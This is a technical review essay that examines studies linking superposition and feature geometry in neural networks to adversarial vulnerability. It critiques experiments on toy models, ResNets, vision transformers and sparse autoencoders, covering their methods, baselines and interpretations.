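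The design makes this result very likely. Error grows with the square of a feature's strength, so losing a robust feature adds (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much error as losing a non-robust one. Losing all 70 non-robust features adds about a thirteenth as much error as losing a single robust one. The attack is also scaled to the length of the whole input, almost all of which comes from the robust features. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attacker's budget is about 0.94. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change it by nearly five times its maximum strength. An active robust feature has a strength of at least 5.4, so the same budget can change it by less than a fifth.

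In this experiment, "non-robust" means weak. The term comes from work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) on image classifiers, where a non-robust feature helps predict the correct label but stops helping under attack. The toy model has no labels to predict, and Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is only an approximation. A fairer test would give both groups of features the same strength and vary only how easily an attacker can change them.

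The contrast with ordinary training is more informative, because the weak features survived there. But the cut-off of 0.01 favours the ordinary model. The tied weights multiply a feature's strength by the square of its vector's length, so a vector of length 0.1 passes easily even though the output recovers only 1 per cent of the feature.

Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently removed more features at those levels. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of model dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept them all. The effect therefore holds within a range of sparsity levels, but the results are weak evidence of how common it is.

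Two of the paper's supporting results add less than they seem to. The paper reports that "superposition" and "representational power" fall together, but it defines the first as ‖W‖²_F/20 and the second as ‖W‖²_F, so one is always a twentieth of the other. It also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the kept ones, but it defines interference using WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden neurons rather than the 100 features it averages over.

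The reported values near −1 for opposite features suggest that the calculation really used WᵀW with every vector rescaled to length 1. If so, the rescaling gave the almost-zero vectors of dropped features the same length as the others. The interference values for dropped features would then reflect directions that the model barely uses.

The experiments show that features per dimension can fall because the model stores fewer features. This would also affect feature dimensionality, because the dimensionalities can't add up to more than 20. With 100 stored features, the average is at most 0.2, while with 30 it is at most 0.67.

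### Reconstruction error in trained networks

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s that another group had trained on ImageNet, three of them adversarially at increasing attack strengths. SAEs limited to 8, 16 or 32 active entries at a time all had lower error on the more robust networks.

The paper lists the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, so either the list or the network's name must be wrong. The comparison still holds if all the networks had the same architecture, but the size of the SAEs is unclear. With eight entries per neuron, the dictionary for the last stage had either 4,096 or 16,384 entries.

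Gorton and Lewis knew of no change besides reduced superposition that would lower the SAE's error, but having fewer features active at once could also lower it. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions stores 100 features at right angles, with 40 active at a time. An SAE limited to 32 active entries has to leave out eight of them. If the layer instead stores 400 features at right angles, with ten active at a time, the SAE's error can fall to zero, although there is no superposition in either case. If all the features are equally common and equally strong, the number of effective features rises from 100 to 400.

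Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found lower reconstruction error in an adversarially trained language model too. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on a further billion tokens, and made one robust by attacking the vectors that represent the input tokens during training. After training, an attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 nats and the robust copy's by 0.36. SAEs trained on the residual stream entering block 8 had 2.65 per cent less error on the robust copy, or about 12 per cent less when the activations were normalised. In prompts that require a choice between two names, 1,196 dictionary entries were active at the relevant positions in the robust copy, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy.

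Elimadi also measured, without an SAE, how quickly the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix shrink from largest to smallest. They shrank faster in models with stronger adversarial training, so more of the variance lay along a few directions. Elimadi takes this as evidence that the simpler representation isn't an artefact of the SAE. The faster shrinkage also supports another explanation for Gorton and Lewis's result, because activations concentrated along fewer directions are easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

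The SAE results cover only block 8, so they don't show whether the other layers changed in the same way.

### Early layers down, late layers up

Bereska and colleagues trained their ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the full-width network, adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to 50 per cent in the first convolution and the first stage. The number stayed about the same in the middle of the network and increased as much as fourfold in the third and fourth stages. Predicting the change in the fourth stage from the first stage alone would have given the wrong direction. If the counts are sound, this is strong evidence against using one layer's count to track another's.

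The pattern depended on the network's width. At a quarter of the full width, the growth in the late stages disappeared, and the loss in the early stages was smaller.

The effect of adversarial training also depended on task difficulty. In smaller networks that sorted handwritten digits or pictures of clothing into two classes, it increased the number of effective features to as much as twice the baseline. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 per cent, particularly in early layers. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the number and stronger training lowered it. Single-layer networks with eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

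Bereska and colleagues propose that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is short. This fits most of the results, but task demands and capacity have no common scale, so it's hard to predict which will happen. For instance, CIFAR-10 is harder than the digits, yet the late stages of ResNet-18 still gained features on it. One can attribute this to the network's greater capacity, but only after seeing the result. The researchers also have no explanation for why the first layer lost the most features in their MLPs and the second layer in their small convolutional networks.

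Some of the late growth could come from the SAEs, which all used the same sparsity penalty of 0.1. If adversarial training doubled a layer's activations, the squared reconstruction error would grow fourfold but the penalty only twofold, so the penalty would be half as strong relative to the error. In the same group's tests of dictionary size, a weak penalty let the count keep rising as the dictionary grew. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by standardising each network's activations, but Bereska and colleagues list no such step in their settings.

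Each dictionary had four entries per neuron, so the count can't exceed four effective features per neuron. A layer whose count quadrupled must therefore have started with one per neuron or fewer, which means no superposition by this measure. At least some of the new features could have fit without overlapping.

### Do the two results contradict each other?

Gorton and Lewis support the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues say their results contradict it, but the two groups studied different tasks and measured different things.

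| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Measure | SAE reconstruction error | Effective features |
| Dictionary entries per neuron | 8 | 4 |
| Activations | Standardised for each network | No standardisation listed |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Fewer features early, more late |

The difference in tasks alone might explain the results. A ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity with 1,000 classes than with ten, so on Bereska and colleagues' account it should be more likely to lose features on ImageNet. The measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. In the example with 100 and 400 perpendicular features, reconstruction error fell while the number of effective features rose, and superposition was absent throughout.

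The results count against the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of effective features. They don't show that superposition is harmless, because a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more interference. Applying both measures to the same networks, with standardised activations and clean images, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

### Averaging over layers

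Bereska and colleagues justify their parameter-weighted average by assuming that "computationally intensive layers" better represent the network. But in ResNet-18, the layers with the most parameters don't do most of the computation. The table's values, calculated from the standard design for 32-by-32-pixel images, exclude normalisation and the classification head.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Weights | Share of weights | Multiplications per image | Share of multiplications |
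|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,728 | 0.02% | 2 million | 0.3% |
| Stage 1 | 147,456 | 1.3% | 151 million | 27% |
| Stage 2 | 524,288 | 4.7% | 134 million | 24% |
| Stage 3 | 2,097,152 | 18.8% | 134 million | 24% |
| Stage 4 | 8,388,608 | 75.2% | 134 million | 24% |

Each stage after the first has about four times as many weights as the one before, but applies them at a quarter as many positions in the image. The four stages therefore do almost equal amounts of computation, but stage 4 has three quarters of the weights.

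The choice of weights can determine whether the network as a whole seems to have gained or lost features. If adversarial training halved the number of effective features in every part except stage 4, where it raised the number by a quarter, the parameter-weighted average of the ratios would be 0.248 × 0.5 + 0.752 × 1.25 = 1.06, an apparent increase of 6 per cent. Weighting by multiplications would give 0.68, and weighting the five parts equally would give 0.65.

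Because of the weighting, the finding that wider ResNets gain more features under adversarial training is mainly a result about stage 4. The finding comes from fitting a line to the change in effective features as attacks grew stronger. The average slope rose steeply across four widths.

The slopes are also hard to compare between datasets. The double-width ResNet had a slope close to 80, so its count would grow by about 80 times its original value per unit of attack strength. At 0.3, the highest strength the researchers list, the count would reach about 25 times its original value. Counts in the full-width network's layers grew at most fourfold, so the CIFAR-10 attacks were presumably much weaker than 0.3.

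Each slope also pools counts from clean images and images attacked at the strength used in training. Attacked images tend to activate more dictionary entries, so the slope could be positive even if the way the network stores features hadn't changed. The separate results for clean images are a better guide to the network itself.

No weighted average can summarise layers whose measurements change in opposite directions. The weighting used in this case also gives the first convolution and stage 1 little more than 1 per cent of the average, although any change an attacker makes to an image must pass through them first.

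## Testing the link with targeted attacks

The effect of an adversarial attack passes through every layer, so a successful attack directly reveals part of the network's input–output relation. Researchers can then check whether the geometry of a single layer predicts that part of the relation.

Predictions about an attack can cover its direction (which inputs it changes and which outputs move) or its success rate (how often a change of a given size causes a wrong output). Experiments on toy models support both kinds of prediction. In deep networks, the evidence is fairly good for predictions of direction but poor for predictions of success rate.

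### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues measured how well attacks succeeded and found that vulnerability rose with features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis reproduced the experiment and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two across models trained at different levels of sparsity. The test inputs became sparser along with the training inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to exploit.

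The original attacks each moved one output as far as possible, which Gorton and Lewis point out may be a poor way to raise the total error over all outputs. In their main experiment, they instead added a little noise to the input and took one step along the gradient of the total error. Vulnerability still rose with features per dimension, but it dipped sharply where the models stored their features in opposite pairs.

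They leave the dip unexplained, but the interference matrix WᵀW may explain it. Before the ReLU, an attack of length ε can move the output vector by at most ε times the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions stores 40 features of length 1 in opposite pairs, one pair per dimension. The largest eigenvalue is 2. If the layer instead gives ten features a dimension each and spreads the other 30 evenly over the remaining ten dimensions, there are still two features per dimension on average, but the largest eigenvalue is 3. The largest eigenvalue can never be smaller than the number of features per dimension, so the opposite pairs are as safe as any arrangement with two features per dimension. Models just before or after the dip may be more vulnerable because their features are spread less evenly.

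Feature dimensionality would distinguish these two layers. Every feature in the first has half a dimension, while each feature in the second has either a whole dimension or a third of one. If adversarial training makes the arrangement more even, that might also explain why the adversarially trained models were more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

### Predicting the attack itself

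A harder test is to predict which inputs an attack will change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier for this purpose in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They presented an extended, retitled version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

The classifier's input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one group per class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes k, and a decoder outputs one score per class. The experimenters can use the same rule to recompute the correct class after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

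In one attack from class 2 to class 6, the altered input did not simply have more evidence for class 6. The attack also raised and lowered the inputs of unrelated classes, in what looked like an arbitrary pattern. The geometry explains the pattern. Let w_s and w_t be the decoder vectors of the source class and the target class. The target's score exceeds the source's by

z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s) · W_e x

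This is linear in the input x, so among all changes of a given length, the one that raises it most is parallel to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The entry for input i is v_i · (w_t − w_s), where v_i is the vector the encoder uses to write that input into the bottleneck. An attacker therefore raises inputs whose vectors point more towards the target class than the source class, and lowers those whose vectors point the other way. Although the encoder and decoder were separate, training nearly aligned their vectors for each class, so the classifier behaved much like the toy model with tied weights.

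To test whether real attacks have this form, Stevinson and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and pulls the result back within the permitted distance of the original input. They measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting changes and those given by the formula. An independent group replicated the experiment in 2026. Random changes have a cosine of about 0 with the formula's changes, but most don't fool the network, so the group added a baseline of random changes that did.

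| Classes | Dimensions | PGD, original study | PGD, replication | Random but successful, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

A successful change has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, so it will usually point at least partly in the best direction. So in the smallest classifier, 0.97 should be compared with 0.64 rather than 0. The replicators think their values are higher because they kept running PGD after the network's answer first changed.

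The match is weaker evidence about superposition than it looks. If s is the correct class, the gradient of the classifier's training loss is the sum, over every wrong class c, of p_c W_eᵀ(w_c − w_s), where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. When one wrong class dominates the sum, the gradient points in the formula's direction. PGD follows the gradient, so in a linear network it almost had to find that direction. The replicators saw the same match when the bottleneck had a dimension for every class and the attacks failed.

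Two variations have less predictable results. Stevinson and colleagues added offsets and a ReLU to the decoder and still found cosines of 0.96 and 0.92 in the two larger classifiers. They also tried Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only observes how trial changes affect the scores. In the classifier with 90 classes, its cosine with the formula was 0.55, well below PGD's but well above the 0.21 for random successful changes.

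### Removing the interference

If interference makes the classifier vulnerable, removing it should make the attacks fail. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class vectors, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any strength they tried. The task makes this outcome very likely because, unlike the label of a photograph, the correct answer is defined by the sums, and a network that computes them exactly is right for every input, including altered ones.

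In a more informative control, they forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not perturb that class's inputs. The formula predicts this, because a vector perpendicular to both w_t and w_s has an inner product of zero with their difference. Feature dimensionality is enough to make the prediction here. If a class has a whole dimension to itself, and the network reads and writes each class along the same vector, perturbing that class's inputs does not help attacks between other classes.

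Crowding also affected success. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
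| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The original study and the replication both found that robustness fell as classes per dimension rose. The original study also concluded that, at the same ratio, more dimensions improve robustness. The replication doesn't consistently support this. Its five-dimensional network was less robust than its two-dimensional one with two classes per dimension, and about equally robust with three. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and their attacks used random starting points and five restarts, which the paper described but the released code lacked. Part of the apparent benefit of extra dimensions may therefore come from a weaker attack.

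The replicators also attacked every ordered pair of classes separately. Attacks succeeded more often when the pair's decoder vectors interfered more. This is the most direct evidence that one layer's geometry predicts attack success, but it comes from a network with only one hidden layer.

### The same dimensionality, different attacks

Stevinson and colleagues argue that the rank of the class vectors doesn't determine an attack. Their example compares two models, each with three classes in two dimensions. In both models, the vectors for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rank is 2. The vector for class 3 is (0.71, 0.71) in model A and (0.71, −0.71) in model B. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the target vector minus the source vector, w_t − w_s, is (−1, 1). Its inner product with class 3's vector is 0 in model A and −1.41 in model B. An attacker would therefore ignore class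 3's inputs in model A and strongly suppress them in model B.

The two models in this example have the same feature dimensionalities, 2/3 for classes 1 and 2 and 1/2 for class 3. The models differ only in the sign of one inner product, and the formula for D_i removes that sign by squaring. So even in a network with one hidden layer, a full list of dimensionalities may not show which inputs an attack will change. The signed interference matrix does show this, and most of these experiments test that matrix rather than D_i.

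Experiments on transfer support the same point. An attack transfers if a change designed to fool one network also fools another. If two networks have the same class geometry apart from a rotation, the rotation cancels in W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) and the best attack is identical. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starts and varied how the classes occurred together. When classes were active independently, each network arranged them differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes were active in fixed pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When the classes followed a cycle, with neighbours often active together, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98 per cent transferred. The corresponding figures in the 2025 version of the paper were 18, 32 and 94 per cent. The ratio of classes to dimensions was the same throughout, so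 it can't predict on its own whether an attack will transfer.

The replicators found the same trend but question part of the explanation. According to the original study, classes that often occur together get perpendicular vectors, which keeps them from interfering. The replicators saw this when the bottleneck had spare capacity. In tight bottlenecks, paired classes instead collapsed onto a shared direction, much as correlated features did in some of Elhage and colleagues' toy models.

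In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley used the geometry to design an attack by hand. They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with two branches that shared 128 features and a final classifier. One branch passed the features straight to the classifier. The other compressed them to two dimensions and then recovered them as the toy model does. In the two-dimensional layer, the vectors for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley drew a black-and-white image that combined a 3 with a 0. The branch with the bottleneck classified it as a 5, while the other branch favoured 3. Both branches received the same features, so the bottleneck must have caused the error. However, this is a single example in a very small layer, and they drew a new image rather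 than slightly altering an existing one.

### From the classification head to the pixels

In a deep classifier, a long nonlinear computation separates the pixels from the class vectors. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the class vectors still predict attacks on the pixels. Their main network was a 12-layer vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They added a linear bottleneck of m dimensions after the last layer, followed by the classification head. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, m was 2, 3, 5 or 10.

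They compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. The first comes from the classification head alone and contains, for every class c,

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

This is how much the score of class c would change if the attack moved the bottleneck straight along w_t − w_s. The second list comes from the pixels and contains

a_c = g_c · δ

where δ is the change to the image and g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels. To a first approximation, a_c is how much the attack really changes the score. They left the source and target classes out and calculated the correlation between the two lists over the remaining classes. The attack raises the target and lowers the source by design, so including them would have inflated the result.

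One attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as the head's geometry predicted. Across attacks on the vision transformer that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, the average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. From two dimensions to ten, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and from 0.70 to 0.15 in MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention. Under stronger attacks on the vision transformer, the correlation still fell as dimensions increased, but by less, from 0.78 to 0.30 at 8/255.

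Class vectors had more room in wider bottlenecks, and the mean absolute cosine between them fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten. Attacks then disturbed the other classes less, so there was less of a pattern to predict from the geometry.

### What the earlier layers contribute

A short derivation shows what the correlation tests. Let J be the Jacobian of the bottleneck with respect to the image. It has a row for each bottleneck dimension and a column for each pixel value, and each entry gives how much that dimension changes when that pixel value changes slightly. J contains the first-order effect of every layer before the head. If W is the head's weight matrix, with one row w_c per class, the pixel gradient of class c's score is

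g_c = Jᵀw_c

Suppose the attacker can change the image by a vector of limited length, the l2 version of the attack. To first order, the best change is parallel to the gradient of z_t − z_s:

δ ∝ Jᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Putting this into a_c = g_c · δ for every class gives, apart from a positive scale factor that doesn't affect a correlation,

a = W J Jᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The list from the head is r = W(w_t − w_s), so the two lists differ only by the matrix JJᵀ. If an attacker can move the bottleneck equally easily in every direction through the earlier layers, JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the correlation is 1. Otherwise, changing the pixels moves the bottleneck more easily along some of the head's directions than others.

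For example, let w_t − w_s be (1, 1), and let two other classes have head vectors (1, −0.5) and (0, 1). Based on the head alone, their scores should change by 0.5 and 1. If an attacker can move the first bottleneck dimension twice as far as the second with the same effort, JJᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual changes are then proportional to 3.5 and 1, so the prediction is wrong even about which score changes more.

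A high correlation is therefore evidence that the earlier layers treat the head's directions roughly alike, but not that any feature keeps its dimensionality from layer to layer, because very different chains of layers can have the same JJᵀ. The condition may also be easy to meet, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a few random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular. Repeating the test with random weights in the earlier layers would show how much of the agreement depends on what those layers have learned.

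The attacks in the experiment limited the change to each pixel value separately and took several steps, so the formula describes them only approximately. With a single step, such an attack uses only the sign of each entry of Jᵀ(w_t − w_s). If the pixel gradients are roughly normally distributed and similar in scale across the image, using only the signs mostly changes the overall scale of a.

### Why few dimensions make agreement easier

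With a one-dimensional bottleneck, JJᵀ is a single non-negative number, so unless it is zero, the correlation is exactly 1 whatever the earlier layers do. Two dimensions allow only slightly more disagreement. To raise the target relative to the source, the attack must move the bottleneck in a direction within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s. A random direction that meets this condition has an average cosine of 0.64 with w_t − w_s in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. If the other class vectors are spread evenly around zero, the expected correlation between r and a equals this cosine.

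| Data | Bottleneck dimensions | Measured correlation | Expected from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The baseline is rough, especially in the fourth row, because the eight remaining class vectors can't spread evenly over ten dimensions. Relative to the baseline, though, the result that looks strongest is the correlation of 0.61 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 20 dimensions. It is more than three times its baseline, while the headline value of 0.89 is only 1.4 times its own. The geometry seems to predict the direction of attacks on deep networks, but the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 exaggerates how much this depends on superposition.

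The correlation also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. As in any linear bottleneck, multiplying the encoder by an invertible matrix M and the head by M⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged. This means a stays the same, but r generally changes. For any one image with an invertible JJᵀ, some M turns JJᵀ into the identity matrix and raises the first-order correlation to 1. A different M could lower it. The measured values therefore reflect both the network's behaviour and the coordinates that training happened to produce.

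### Direction and success come apart

The geometry of the head was much worse at predicting success. Stevinson and colleagues report the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without an attack of 2/255. The last column is the accuracy with the attack divided by the accuracy without it, which estimates the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class vectors | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Share surviving |
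|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

The overlap between class vectors fell to a fifth of its original value, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and the share of images that survived the attack fell slightly. In the small classifier, going from four classes per dimension to one raised accuracy under attack from 11.1 to 98.7 per cent.

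Stevinson and colleagues use the flat accuracies to answer a different objection, that tight bottlenecks make networks more fragile simply by making them less capable. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur or noise, fell from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent as the bottleneck tightened, in step with accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack did not follow this pattern, so they conclude that vulnerability isn't a general effect of lost capacity. This is a fair answer, but if interference in the head were the main source of vulnerability, widening the bottleneck should have helped much more than it did.

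A weaker attack might reveal a difference, since this one succeeded on at least four fifths of the correctly classified images in every network. It seems more likely, though, that the wide-bottleneck networks have other weaknesses, perhaps in earlier layers. This is consistent with the claim by Stevinson and colleagues that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They expect an attack to use whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Bereska and colleagues also found that adversarial training can increase effective features while making a network more robust, so a count of features doesn't predict attack success any more reliably than the overlap of class vectors does.

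### Weight decay in place of a bottleneck

Most classifiers have far more dimensions than classes before the final layer, so an added bottleneck may make superposition look more important than it is. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck, leaving 384 dimensions for ten classes. They varied the strength of weight decay, which tends to concentrate activations along fewer directions. They defined effective dimension as the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

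| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between head and pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require an engineered bottleneck. The random-direction baseline would rise too, from about 0.15 in 29 dimensions to 0.34 in six, but by much less than the measured correlation did.

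However, effective dimension doesn't determine the correlation. Networks with an effective dimension of 10 had a correlation of 0.40, while those with an explicit bottleneck of the same size had 0.16. As the effective dimension fell from 10 to 9, the correlation rose by 0.28, but it didn't change between 8 and 6. Weight decay also acts on every layer, so it may change JJᵀ as well as the head. If strong weight decay makes the earlier layers treat the head's directions more evenly, the correlation would rise even if the overlaps between class vectors stayed the same.

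The pattern of overlaps may also depend on the classifier's accuracy. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 developed similar patterns from different random starts, with classes such as cat and dog close together. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the bottleneck experiment with a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that changed between runs. They suggest that the consistent patterns reflect which classes a network confuses, and a nearly perfect classifier hardly confuses any. If so, their account of transfer implies that attacks relying on the head's geometry should transfer less well between strong classifiers.

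### What attacks do in the layers between

These predictions all use the geometry of the last layer, where the features are known because they are the classes. Applying the same test to an earlier layer requires an SAE to supply the features. Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this with a 12-layer image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They attacked 10,000 images and passed the original and altered images through SAEs with 49,152 dictionary entries.

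The researchers first replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network continue. At layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy on the original images stayed at 99 per cent, and accuracy on the attacked ones rose from 0 to only 1 or 2 per cent. At layer 11, accuracy was 86 per cent on the original images and 11 per cent on the attacked ones. So the SAEs mostly preserved the part of the activations that carried the attack, although the one at layer 11 also lost a noticeable amount of ordinary information. The researchers then compared which entries were active on original, attacked and randomly disturbed images, but they present these comparisons as exploratory. They didn't test one-layer geometry in the middle of the network, which would require using the angles between dictionary vectors to predict an attack.

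Gorton and Lewis counted active SAE entries at successive layers of ResNet-18 and averaged the counts over 100,000 images. They used two attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 1.2 |
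| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 | 2.8 |

They take the rise under PGD as support for their conjecture that interference compounds, with unwanted features in one layer activating more unwanted features in the next. If so, an attack could succeed even when no single layer is especially crowded.

The PGD counts fit this account, but the FGSM counts are harder to reconcile with it. FGSM activated more extra entries than PGD in the first convolution and about as many in stage 1, but hardly any by stage 4. If unwanted features always produced more unwanted features, FGSM's early lead should have grown. The conjecture could still hold if only certain combinations of features produce more, and PGD's repeated steps find those combinations. In that case, the number of extra features at an early layer is a poor predictor of the number later on, which also depends on which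 features they are and how the next layer combines them.

The counts could also rise without interference. PGD is designed to change the final answer, so the largest changes should appear near the output in any network. Gorton and Lewis trained the SAEs on ordinary activations, and an SAE may need many weak entries to describe an activation vector unlike those in its training data. An attack may also raise features that contribute legitimately to the wrong class, like the 16 perpendicular features in the earlier example, which each have a whole dimension. Separating these explanations would require predicting from the overlaps in one layer which entries an attack should activate in the next, then checking whether removing those entries makes the attack fail.

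## Testing the link with mechanistic analysis

An attack on the pixels changes many features at once, so it can't isolate the effect of one feature's overlaps. Mechanistic analysis comes closer to isolating it, because researchers can change a single feature inside the network and trace the effects through later layers. The methods differ in how far they trace a change and what they hold fixed, so some are relevant to the tracking claim and others to the prediction claim.

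### Changing one feature

To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its activation to zero or to its average, runs the rest of the network, and compares the outputs. To patch a feature, the researcher instead sets its activation to the value it has on a different input.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used patching to study how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature is

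m("The teacher", with the feature set to its value for "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

A large value means that this feature alone moves the model towards the plural. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated each effect by multiplying the gradient of m by the change in the feature. In the earliest layers, a single gradient gave values that were too low, so they averaged the gradients at ten points between the two activations.

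They then kept the features with the largest effects and set everything else to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes, including some for the SAEs' errors, accounted for most of the model's performance. When they used neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to account for half.

The SAEs had 64 dictionary entries per dimension. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with the same ratio to count at least 5,600 effective features in one MLP of this model. That count is consistent with the circuit's size, since it covers all kinds of text and the circuit covers only one grammatical choice. But most of the features that share a layer's limited space evidently have little to do with any particular output.

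Patching measures the effect that the prediction claim is about, so it can test that claim if someone also calculates D_i. It is less useful for the tracking claim because the change in the output doesn't show which later features carried it.

### Jacobians between two dictionaries

To see how features in one place affect features in another, one can train an SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. The Jacobian between them has one entry for each pair of active features:

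J_ki = r_k · (M v_i)

Here v_i is the dictionary vector of input feature i, M is the Jacobian of the MLP itself, and r_k is the second SAE's encoder vector for output feature k. If the MLP passed its input through unchanged and each feature's encoder and dictionary vectors were the same, J would be the interference matrix. D_i does not include M or r_k.

Compared across many inputs, the Jacobian can separate cases that have the same dimensionality, such as the sum and the AND of two bits.

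*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained the two SAEs together and penalised large Jacobian entries, so that each output feature would depend on few input features. Each SAE allowed 32 active features per token, so at most 1,024 entries had to be calculated instead of roughly a billion. With a suitable penalty, the Jacobian became much sparser while the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones.

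A Jacobian describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested large ones. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, where the median activation was 2.5, they lowered single input features by 1. For 97.7 per cent of 10 million input-output feature pairs, the Jacobian gave almost exactly the size of the change in the output feature.

That is a strong result, although the penalty makes most Jacobian entries tiny, so many of the successes are presumably pairs with a near-zero entry and a near-zero effect. It also doesn't show that the MLP only adds features, because the researchers changed one input feature while holding the others fixed, and the product x₁x₂ is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed.

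As a control, they repeated the analysis on networks with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty made a much bigger difference there. The connections therefore reflect something the network learned, which we can't say of many properties of SAEs.

The method can help test the tracking claim by showing whether a feature passes through an MLP alone or mixed with others. It covers one MLP at a time, so it can't by itself test a prediction about the network's output.

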